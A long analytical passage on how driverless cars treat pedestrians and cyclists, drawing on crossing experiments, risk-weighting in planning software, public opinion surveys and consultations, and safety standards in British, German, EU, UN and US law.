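Without a driver, pedestrians have no one to make eye contact with, so several designers have proposed signals on the outside of the car. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, De Clercq and colleagues (2019) had 28 people watch approaching cars in virtual reality and hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. When the car was yielding, people felt safe for more of the time if it displayed a signal. They understood the word "WALK" at once, while lights and a smiling face took some learning.

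A signal that people trust can also mislead them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people each make 50 simulated crossings. In two of these, the signal came on but the car didn't stop. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked into the road because, after a few dozen crossings, they had stopped checking whether the car was slowing down.

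These results favor braking early and visibly over adding a display. Pedestrians already understand a car that slows well before a crosswalk, while a faulty sign can contradict the car's movement. A text sign may also lead someone to walk into the next lane, where a human driver hasn't stopped, and blind people can't read it.

There is much less evidence on whether robotaxis yield reliably at real crosswalks. In late 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo cars repeatedly failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, but one man's experience at one crosswalk can't show how often the whole fleet fails to yield. A proper field test would have a large and varied group of people cross at many places, and compare how often robotaxis and human drivers stopped for them.

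### Millard-Ball's crosswalk game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, a 2018 article by the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball, treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and both lose badly if neither gives way. The payoffs below are invented, with the pedestrian's first in each cell. One unit is the value of saving a few seconds.

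| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Two outcomes are stable. Neither side gains by changing course if the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or if she waits and the car drives on. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks the car is to stop. If that probability is *p*, crossing is worth *p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 99.9%. If a human driver stops 99 times in 100, she expects to lose about 9 units by crossing, so she waits. Because any driver might be drunk, angry or looking at a phone, drivers have the right of way in practice.

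If the car is certain to stop, *p* is 1 and the pedestrian always gains one unit by crossing. Her only reasons to wait are then the law and good manners. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could step out in front of cautious automated vehicles with impunity, and that the cars would move slowly wherever many people walk.

He described three ways in which cities might develop. In the first, pedestrians dominate, and busy districts become places for walking, with cars dropping passengers at the edge. In the second, governments respond with fences or tougher enforcement against people who cross in the wrong place, as American cities did in the 1920s. In the third, human drivers keep their advantage in crowded areas because pedestrians still fear them, so people in a hurry keep driving themselves.

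The game leaves out braking distance, so the certainty holds only where the car has room to stop. It also assumes that people can tell which cars are automated and that everyone trusts them equally. Someone who doubts that the software can detect her wheelchair has a lower *p* than a pedestrian who trusts it, and will wait longer to cross. If the software detected some people less reliably than others, or if many people believed it did, some people would get less use of the street than others.

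Hulse concludes that the Greenwich results did not support the prediction, because people yielded to the pods on the open stretch and the 267 people surveyed did not think pedestrians would be safer around automated vehicles. But the evidence is mixed. Millard-Ball's model is about crossings, and at the crossing point people were bolder than in earlier studies of ordinary traffic. The survey also took place before anyone had encountered a pod. People would need repeated experience to learn that the vehicles always stop, and five weeks with four pods could not provide much.

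Reports from American cities suggest that companies may change how their cars behave, which his scenarios do not cover. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like impatient human drivers, and quoted a Waymo manager who called the aim "confidently assertive". With the payoffs above, a pedestrian who becomes only 99.5% sure that the car will stop expects to lose about 4 units by crossing, so she waits. A car that edges forward at a crosswalk could therefore win back priority without touching anyone or worsening the company's crash record. How far the law allows this is a question for regulators, but observers could use the experiments' approach to detect it, by recording how long people wait for robotaxis before and after a software update.

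### How planning software counts risk

A car's planning software usually scores each path the car might take. For each moment of the next few seconds, it multiplies the probability of a collision with each person nearby by how severe the collision would be. It then adds up the results, often giving less weight to later moments. In the following invented case, a robotaxi with one passenger overtakes a cyclist while a van approaches.

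| | Pass close to the cyclist | Swing wide, nearer the van |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Severity for the robotaxi's passenger | 1 | 40 |
| Severity for the cyclist or van driver | 100 | 40 |
| Passenger's risk, per 100,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Other person's risk, per 100,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Total risk, per 100,000 | 202 | 80 |

The robotaxi passes close to the cyclist if its software counts only the passenger's risk, and swings wide if it counts everyone's. It could also wait eight seconds behind the cyclist until the van has gone, which removes nearly all the risk. Whether it waits depends on the penalty the engineers set for delay. At 5 points a second, the penalty for waiting is 40, which is lower than for either manoeuvre. At 20 points a second it is 160, and the robotaxi overtakes.

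Adding up everyone's risk doesn't settle whose view of the situation the software uses. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. One may suffer more in a crash, as a cyclist does, or know less about what the other will do. For example, a driver can't predict at all what a car overtaking through his blind spot will do, even though that car can predict his movements well.

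One planner estimates how uncertain each other road user is about its own next move and calculates the risk from their standpoint as well as the car's. Researchers tested it in 683 simulated scenes in three modes: one counted only the car's own risk, one counted only the risk to others, and a collective mode averaged the two. Compared with the first mode, the collective mode lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7%. Counting only the risk to others worked worst overall, since it put the car in much more danger without reliably protecting others any better.

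In one scene, the car had to merge into a line of traffic. The planner took a narrow gap when it assumed that the other drivers could easily predict its move, and slowed and merged further back when it assumed that they couldn't. Pedestrians would benefit from the same caution, because a car that accounted for their uncertainty about its next move would not surprise them at a crosswalk.

The simulations covered junctions, merges and a highway, so they provide no direct evidence about pedestrians. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, whereas real people speed up, hesitate and step back. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other vehicles' level of uncertainty by hand, because models for estimating it are still rudimentary. Their formula averages risk across all other road users, so unless engineers correct for this, a danger to one pedestrian counts for less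 against travel time as more vehicles come into range.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, would give road users claims to safety of different strengths, so that a child on foot might come before a passenger's comfort. Like Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, they deny that the software is a moral agent, and they leave people to choose how much weight each claim gets. But they think these weights matter mainly in abnormal situations, such as an unavoidable crash, because in regular driving the car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. The merging experiment is evidence against that limit, because the choice of whose risk to count changed how much danger each road user was in even when nothing had gone wrong.

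## What surveys and consultations say

Evans and colleagues would let people choose how much weight a car's software gives to each road user's safety, which requires finding out what people want. Most pollsters have asked whether people would ride in a driverless car. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how comfortable they would be doing so, and 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, used 2024 surveys from 29 countries and found that 57% of adults were uncomfortable with the idea. Differences between countries explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, so a national average is a poor guide to what any one resident thinks. Questions about riding also don't measure how people feel about walking or cycling near driverless cars, and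 a person may be more or less comfortable with that than with riding in one.

### Sharing the street

Waymo began testing in Toronto in October 2026, under a pilot programme run by the province of Ontario. In mid-November the polling firm Liaison Strategies surveyed 1,000 residents by automated phone call. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 45% thought driverless cars would make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19% thought they would make them safer. Most (64%) supported tests with a human at the wheel, but only 36% supported paid rides without one, and 51% opposed them. When Liaison offered four choices for next steps, 30% chose a trial of driverless rides in selected areas and 11% chose an ongoing paid service. Some people who dislike the idea of driverless rides would apparently accept a limited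 trial.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, a poll of Americans, covered three positions on the street.

| How people would feel as | Safe | Unsafe | Of which very unsafe | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger in a driverless car | 26% | 63% | 35% | 10% |
| A driver in a city with driverless cars | 25% | 63% | 28% | 12% |
| A pedestrian in a city with driverless cars | 25% | 64% | 34% | 11% |

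The answers are nearly the same for all three, although a pedestrian has much less protection than a passenger. People probably answered from a general feeling about the technology, without working out how exposed they would be. Attitudes do vary between groups. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 54% of women said they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with driverless cars, compared with 35% of men.

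Waymo's crash record with pedestrians is much more favourable than the poll would suggest. Toronto residents' doubts can still be reasonable, because Waymo built its record mostly in cities with little snow, and a question about "driverless cars" also covers companies that publish no comparable figures. But a poll measures what people expect and is not evidence of how often the cars hit anyone.

### People who already live beside robotaxis

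Los Angeles offers little support for the idea that familiarity with robotaxis reduces fear of them. Between February and May 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo already ran a paid service. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9% considered AVs safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any way of travelling in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted the software or the human drivers around it. Respondents did distinguish safety from crashes from safety from harassment, as 21% of women felt safe from harassment in a driverless taxi, compared with 13% in a taxi with a driver.

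The county is much larger than Waymo's service area, and only 5% of those surveyed had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, so many may rarely have encountered one. Opinion looks different in San Francisco, where the cars are much harder to avoid. GrowSF, a local political group, found in July 2025 that about two-thirds of the city's voters supported robotaxis, up from fewer than half in September 2023. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, describes a similar pattern nationally, with attitudes improving only where the cars have arrived.

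Experience may well be the cause, but San Francisco's voters were also judging different cars, because Cruise, which had a much higher crash rate than Waymo, left the city's streets in October 2023. A better study would survey the same people before and after a service opened, and do the same with residents of a similar city without one. Toronto would suit such a study because Waymo doesn't plan to carry passengers there until 2028.

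### Whether the cars should carry a label

In 2022 Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology at University College London, reported on a survey of about 4,800 people in Britain. About 87% agreed that other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself, and 4% disagreed. In a smaller group of experts, 44% agreed and 28% disagreed.

The argument for labelling driverless cars is partly one of principle, that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. If the cars are being tested, the people around them are part of the test and should at least know about it. A label could also help a pedestrian decide whether to rely on eye contact, and help an injured pedestrian report what hit her. But some developers fear that people would deliberately brake in front of a labelled car or step into its path, which would distort what the company learns about normal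 traffic. A label might also imply that everyone else has to make allowances for the car.

This last objection is the most serious, because companies have so often asked bystanders to adapt. But unlike a beacon, a label goes on the vehicle and requires nothing of bystanders. Robotaxis are already easy to recognise by their sensors and logos. Labelling matters more for privately owned cars that can switch between a human driver and software, because from the pavement they may look like any other car.

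### Whose safety comes first

Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, asked British people how a self-driving shuttle bus should behave. They analysed 1,502 online responses from late 2022, in which people rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Average agreement was 5.23 that the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, and a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint. Average agreement was higher, at 6.96, that the bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who stepped out unexpectedly, even at some risk to passengers. It was 3.39 that the bus should pull into smaller gaps to make up lost time. Reed and colleagues recruited mostly through Facebook, so these averages may not match those of the whole population.

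The researchers also held two workshops in London, with 15 people in all. The participants thought the safety of other road users was at least as important as that of passengers, and perhaps more so. They raised the objection about consent on their own, reasoning that passengers had chosen the technology and other road users might not have.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied the same choice in ordinary traffic. They showed each German participant one of 29 scenes in which a driverless car travelled between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right through 99 positions. Moving it closer to one road user raised the chance of hitting that road user, and the middle position made a collision least likely overall. Participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

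On average, people moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer passengers, accepting a higher total chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. The shift was small, a little over two positions for each extra passenger when the other vehicle held one. People who imagined themselves inside the driverless car chose much the same positions, although moving away from the middle put them at greater risk. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 participants correctly identified the middle as safest for the car's passenger, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

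Respondents gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Cyclists' greater vulnerability couldn't be the reason, because everyone in a collision died in the survey's scenarios. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the extra room could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others, which is again the idea of reciprocity. But as the number of people in the other car increased, respondents moved the driverless car closer to the cyclist. Deciding by the number of people at risk puts anyone who travels alone at a disadvantage, as most pedestrians and cyclists do.

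The assumption that everyone dies also removes the main difference between a cyclist and a person in a car. A more realistic version, in which the cyclist dies and the car's occupants are bruised, might produce a much larger shift in the cyclist's favour. Krügel and Uhl suggest that software trained on a representative sample's judgements could help build a kind of collective consensus, but their experiment covers only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly, and these people may think differently from the rest.

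### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues described the Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment, in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to its website chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill, for example three elderly people crossing against the signal or three passengers. The site collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People mostly preferred to save the larger group and the young.

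The Moral Machine's scenes left out probability, non-fatal injuries and nearly everything that happens in normal driving, and they offered no way to refuse the choice. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a much smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that added an option to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share of people who would save someone of higher social status over someone of lower status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, has said the team included social status partly to show why such results should not dictate policy.

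### Who turns up to consultations

Consultations let people set conditions that a poll's fixed answers don't allow. Between 2018 and 2021 the Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted three times on automated vehicles. They asked whether a car should ever be allowed to mount the pavement, break the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports very mixed replies. The cyclists' charity Cycling UK objected to judging the cars by total casualties.

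Ricci and colleagues noticed that developers mostly discussed rare exceptions, while members of the public in focus groups around Bristol asked about everyday encounters, such as how the car would overtake a cyclist or whether it would give way to someone waiting to cross a side road. They also asked whether the cars would make their cities better places to live, which the technical consultations hardly addressed.

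In the United States, a coalition of about 60 groups, including cycling, pedestrian and disability organisations, published its demands in 2020. It wanted a "vision test" to prove that a car can detect everyone on the road, including wheelchair users and people with dark skin. It also asked for vehicles that disabled people can board, and for cities to keep their power to regulate.

Disabled people have disagreed about driverless cars. In August 2023 California's utilities commission heard more than six hours of public comment before voting three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Blind speakers supported the cars, and some said human drivers had refused to carry their guide dogs. Wheelchair users objected that they couldn't get into the cars. Less than eight weeks after the vote, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

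Hearings like this favour people who can spare a working day and organisations that employ someone to write submissions. Children never appear, though they are among the people detectors most often miss. Automated phone polls are hard for deaf people to answer. Nine people who had agreed to attend the London workshops didn't come. The purpose of an exercise also matters. Reed and colleagues hope that engaging the public will keep "a minority of vocal opponents" from stopping new transport technology. An exercise with that aim might still improve how the cars drive, but it is a poor way for residents to refuse the cars.

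### What a poll can prove about consent

A person consents for herself, to something definite, and can usually change her mind. In a Toronto survey conducted by automated calls, 64% of respondents supported testing and 18% wanted to end it. The supporters' answers did not give Waymo permission or waive anyone else's claim to safety. The opponents did not gain a veto either, and giving one to every objector would stop ordinary traffic too.

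Ontario had already approved the tests, and they were under way a month before Liaison polled Toronto's residents. Those residents could give a pollster their views, while residents of Chandler had turned to throwing rocks, but neither group could change the decision by answering a question. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, a company that can ignore public opinion dominates people even when 64% of them approve.

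Polls are better evidence about how freely people use the street. Someone who thinks the cars are dangerous may cross less often or take a longer route, even if she is wrong about the danger. Her mistake wouldn't justify a ban, but it gives a city good reason to publish separate figures for pedestrians and to require cars to brake early and visibly. A city should compare the answers of people who walk or cycle every day with those of people who mostly drive, because a majority could consist largely of those who bear the least risk.

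### How far public opinion should count

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argue that lawmakers should give real weight to public opinion, but they don't think the majority is automatically right. They say that questions about who bears risk in traffic need broad public debate, and that moral theory has to make sense to the people who will live by it. In their method, researchers first remove biased answers from the survey data. The better a policy fits both the remaining answers and the leading moral theories, the more support it has. If the result is still unclear, the decision rests on human rights.

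Moral Machine participants favoured saving the young, but 61.1% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose treating young and old equally. Utilitarians would tend to save younger people, who have more years ahead of them, while Kantians forbid choosing by personal characteristics. Some argue that the right not to suffer discrimination should decide the matter, so the car should ignore age.

Hölzer, who is at Hamburg University of Technology and also works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, welcomes the attention to public opinion but thinks researchers have been asking about the wrong situations. Cars can't reliably detect a person's age or status, can't always count the people in front of them, and can't determine in advance who will die. He adds that human rights may rule out the worst policies without showing which of the others to choose.

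He also challenges the book's main empirical claim, that most people want to save the larger group even when they can choose equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair put that majority at 81.6%. According to Hölzer's reading of the study's supplementary data, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives. If he is right, the preference for saving more lives, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine, arose largely because participants could not choose equal treatment.

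He proposes that a car facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve. A swerve can endanger people whom the car hasn't detected, while braking almost always reduces harm. This is sensible, and it makes opinions about whom to run over mostly unnecessary. But the rule doesn't determine how much room a car should leave when it overtakes a cyclist. Public opinion is more useful for everyday choices like this. A regulator could set a minimum distance after hearing from the cyclists it would protect.

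Even there, some preferences should carry no weight. Moral Machine participants favoured people who were crossing legally about as strongly as they favoured the young, and 53.1% of Bigman and Gray's participants still favoured legal crossers when they could choose equal treatment. Software that followed this preference would take less care around someone crossing mid-block, as Elaine Herzberg was. Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker might not prevent this, because a ban on discrimination by age or sex doesn't cover people who break traffic rules. A better objection is that the penalty would be disproportionate. Where jaywalking is still an offence, it is usually punished with a small fine, and a car that gave jaywalkers less room would add a risk of death.

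## How safe the law requires the cars to be, and for whom

Lawmakers have had to decide how safe driverless cars must be while philosophers and the public still disagree. They have mostly chosen among four standards. The aggregate safety test allows the cars once they lower total casualties. Some governments instead compare the car with a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter because it leaves out drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Other governments forbid any "unreasonable" risk but don't define how much risk that is. Some official advisers want a guarantee that no group of road users ends up worse off. Only that guarantee would be sure to stop a fleet like the one in the invented town, which hurt fewer people in total but more people outside the cars.

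Most of these rules bind a minister or a manufacturer. A pedestrian benefits if officials apply them strictly, but she usually can't go to court just because a car doesn't meet one.

### Edging through a crowd

The Law Commissions asked about cars edging through pedestrians, which would put anyone who didn't move at some risk of injury. Human drivers do this outside stations and football grounds. A car that never did it might be stuck until the crowd cleared, much as Millard-Ball's game predicts. But a company that programs its cars to creep forward has decided in advance to threaten people who have a right to be in the road. The Law Commissions also asked whether a car might mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an ambulance past or to keep traffic moving. The last reason is much weaker, since someone in a wheelchair can't always get out of the way.

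The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 did not settle how safe driverless cars must be, or for whom. Driving on the pavement has been an offence in England since 1835. But under the 2024 Act, a car travels "legally" if it runs "an acceptably low risk" of breaking a traffic law, so ministers can tolerate an occasional breach.

Existing rules give pedestrians more protection against edging. Pedestrians in Britain may cross almost any road wherever they like, because there is no jaywalking law. Since 2022 the Highway Code has included a rule that drivers turning into a side road should give way to anyone crossing it or waiting to cross. But the rule is advisory, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence, so pedestrians can't rely on drivers to give way. A pedestrian who is injured could cite the rule in a claim.

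### Cycling UK's objection to totals

The Law Commissions also considered how safe the cars should be overall. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), they offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In their final report of January 2022, the Law Commissions recommended that Parliament require the transport minister to publish a standard.

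The option based on fault would have protected pedestrians poorly. A child who runs out from behind a parked car has usually caused the accident, so a fleet could hit many such children and still meet the standard of a driver who is never at fault.

Cycling UK objected to the aggregate safety test, the option based on the average driver, because total casualties could fall while walking and cycling became more dangerous, as in the invented town. Waymo's figures don't resolve this objection, because they describe only one fleet and a legal standard has to cover every fleet.

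The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a British government advisory body, took up the same concern in its 2022 report on responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles. It wanted regulators to consider how risk is spread among road users as well as the average risk. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) later warned the transport department that aggregate comparisons with human drivers "risk masking important differences", though it was mainly concerned that human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

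### Britain's 2024 Act and the draft principles

Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if the driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". Courts apply this test to a particular piece of driving after it has happened. The 2024 Act uses nearly the same words to judge software before it goes on the road.

Parliament requires the minister to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. The first is that authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the second is that road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without those cars. The second aim is again a test of national totals, and neither aim mentions pedestrians.

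The department published a draft Statement on June 17, 2026, and took comments until September 9. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final version will go to Parliament for approval in 2027. As of December 2026, Britain has a standard in statute, but the Statement that will explain it is still a draft.

Cycling UK's objection partly shaped the draft. The department had proposed a principle on equality and fairness between groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, and most people who replied liked it. The department now writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. But under the relevant principle, cars need only avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which allows a proportionate increase. If officials weighed the invented town's five extra injuries outside the cars against the 50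 fewer inside them, they might well find the increase proportionate. Deleting the word "disproportionate" would give pedestrians the guarantee that the department's explanation seems to promise.

There is a practical reason for keeping a word of this kind. If officials tracked ten groups, the cars had changed nothing for any of them, and each group had a 5% chance of showing a statistically clear increase in harm by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Under an absolute rule, the fleet would then fail even though it had made no group less safe. Officials could deal with this by naming a few groups in advance, including pedestrians and cyclists, and acting only on increases that persisted.

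Under other, more direct principles, cars should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around children, older people and disabled people. They should also obey traffic law and the Highway Code. Developers who compare their cars with human drivers should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That is the right comparison, but nobody has measured how often such drivers crash.

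The department's answer is to judge how a car behaves, much as an examiner judges a learner. People in the six public workshops it commissioned described careful driving as a set of habits, such as anticipating hazards, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard, that of a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. But a driving test works because a person who stops for one school bus will almost certainly stop for the next. Waymo's cars drove well in most other respects but passed stopped school buses, so good behaviour in a sample of situations is weaker evidence about software than about a person.

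Some people who replied to the department wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to prove anything. That is certainly true for deaths. Traffic in Britain kills about 400 pedestrians a year over some 330 billion miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles without killing one to show that it was safer. A fleet could show this much sooner for injuries. Police record about 19,000 pedestrian casualties a year, or one for every 17 million miles. A fleet that drove 52 million miles without injuring a pedestrian would have beaten that rate with 95% confidence, and Waymo now drives that far in about three months. The minister could set a target for pedestrian injuries that takes effect once a fleet is large enough.

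The department also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent". Some respondents called that level unambitious for machines that never tire, while developers said nobody had defined a higher one. The trade body ITS UK supports the draft as a foundation for regulation. The department's main reasons are that a stricter rule would go beyond the international one and would delay cars that might save lives. The strength of the argument about delay depends on whether companies would stay away from a market as large as London, and the department gives no evidence on that.

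Even once final, the Statement will give pedestrians little to rely on directly. The minister must have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether to authorise a car, but could do so and still approve a car that a campaign group thought unsafe. The group could ask a court to review the decision, but judges in such cases ask whether the minister decided lawfully, and seldom whether they would have decided the same way.

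### Germany and people who are not party to the risk

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. One rule is that governments should license the cars only if, overall, they promise "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving. Under another, which limits how that balance may be achieved, software must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable crash, and those who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

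In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be using the innocent passengers as a means of saving people on the ground. The commission's later rule about non-involved parties applies the same idea to a car that might swerve into someone on the pavement to save the people inside it.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a woman crossing the road, because she is also taking part in traffic. There is a case from reciprocity for covering her, since she puts almost nobody else in danger. Also, if crossing made her "involved", the rule would protect people only where cars rarely go.

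The German parliament kept part of this when it legislated for driverless cars in 2021. Each car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the words about non-involved parties. Being inside the car is arguably not a personal characteristic, so the law as written doesn't forbid a company to favour its passengers.

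German pedestrians can rely more on the ordinary road traffic code, which driverless cars must also obey. Near children, older people and people who need help, a driver has to slow down and be ready to brake, to rule out any danger to them. Courts apply this rule once a driver can see such people or has reason to expect them. Waymo's defence in Santa Monica, that an attentive human would have hit the child harder, would be irrelevant under this rule, because a court would ask why the car was not already going more slowly.

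### The European Union

An expert group appointed by the European Commission and chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, of the Moral Machine, came closest to the guarantee Cycling UK wanted. In non-binding recommendations in 2020, the group said that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or car passengers, should run more risk of harm from automated cars than from conventional driving. It also said the cars should adapt to vulnerable road users, and not the other way round, as Borenstein and colleagues had demanded a year earlier.

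In 2022 the European Commission adopted a binding regulation for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that wants to sell a model in the EU needs approval from a national authority, known as type approval, and the regulation requires it to document that its system is free of "unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users". An annex adds that protecting people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting people inside it.

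Those four words protect bystanders more firmly than anything else in these laws, because they rule out the policy of saving the person in the car. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would go further and put pedestrians first, but a company can comply by counting everyone equally, in which case three passengers would outweigh one pedestrian. The words also apply only to rare emergencies, when a car seldom has time to choose, and not to everyday driving, such as how close a car passes a cyclist.

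The regulation is vaguer about how much risk is reasonable overall. A footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure, and manufacturers may argue for other measures. At an average of 15 mph, that is one death per 150 million miles, or 0.67 per 100 million. The figure covers everyone, so a fleet could meet it even if everyone it killed was a pedestrian. Its pedestrian death rate could then be three times the American national rate of 0.22, though only about the same as the rougher estimate for American city streets. A separate figure for people outside the car could easily have closed this gap.

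### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva that sets vehicle standards approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving, in two documents with nearly the same technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary, one is a UN Regulation that binds each country that applies it under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The other is only a template for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada.

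The binding version is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on July 30, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month. The British government has said it prefers to align with the regulation and expects it in early 2027.

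Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation calls this comparison "a general concept". A proposed amendment to the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would leave each manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies the concept. A manufacturer may model a reference driver or test behaviour, and no method is preferred.

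The main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument from the manufacturer, with supporting data, that the car is safe enough. Officials audit the argument and the company's safety management, and the company must report how its cars perform in use. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These methods would probably have caught Uber in 2018, since it had no formal safety plan, but they are less certain to catch a well-run company that has made a bad judgement.

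"Unreasonable risk" is an engineering term, and the international standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, defines it as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". But an engineer at the company usually applies this definition, followed by an official who reads the company's file. Himmelreich's concern about legitimate authority is relevant here, because nobody asks pedestrians which moral concepts are valid. The safety case may never be made public, and pedestrians can't do much with a standard if they can't see how a company has interpreted it.

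### The United States

American federal law also uses a standard of unreasonable risk. Since 1966 it has defined motor vehicle safety as performance that "protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents", and the public includes people on foot. This definition is the basis for recalls, which can happen before anyone gets hurt, as Waymo's school bus recall did.

The detailed federal standards mostly protect occupants, with rules on seat belts, airbags and roofs. Only a few concern pedestrians. Electric cars must make a sound at low speed, which matters most to blind people. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring new cars, by September 2029, to brake automatically for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. One of the tests simulates a child running out from behind parked cars. That year the agency also proposed requiring car fronts that do less damage to a pedestrian's head, as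 European rules had for years.

No federal standard covers how an automated vehicle drives. Companies certify their own vehicles as meeting the ordinary standards, and no federal official tests the driving before the cars go out, though some states require permits. NHTSA has begun to change this. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for the cars and tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

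Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its car passes, which differs from the UN's approach. A fixed test could give pedestrians a definite standard. If it required the car to stop for a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, anyone could check whether it stopped. But engineers can tune software to a known test, and regulators may not think of a case like Elaine Herzberg's. Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone. China's representative told the UN forum that her country's rule would build on the UN text with more detailed provisions.

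The United States could also adopt the UN template. In January 2026, NHTSA sought public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but a government that decides against adopting it need only explain why in writing. In Congress, the draft *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and submit it to NHTSA, and Smart Cities Dive reports that they could certify it themselves. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. If no official can reject a safety case, it protects pedestrians only as far as the company's own standards do.

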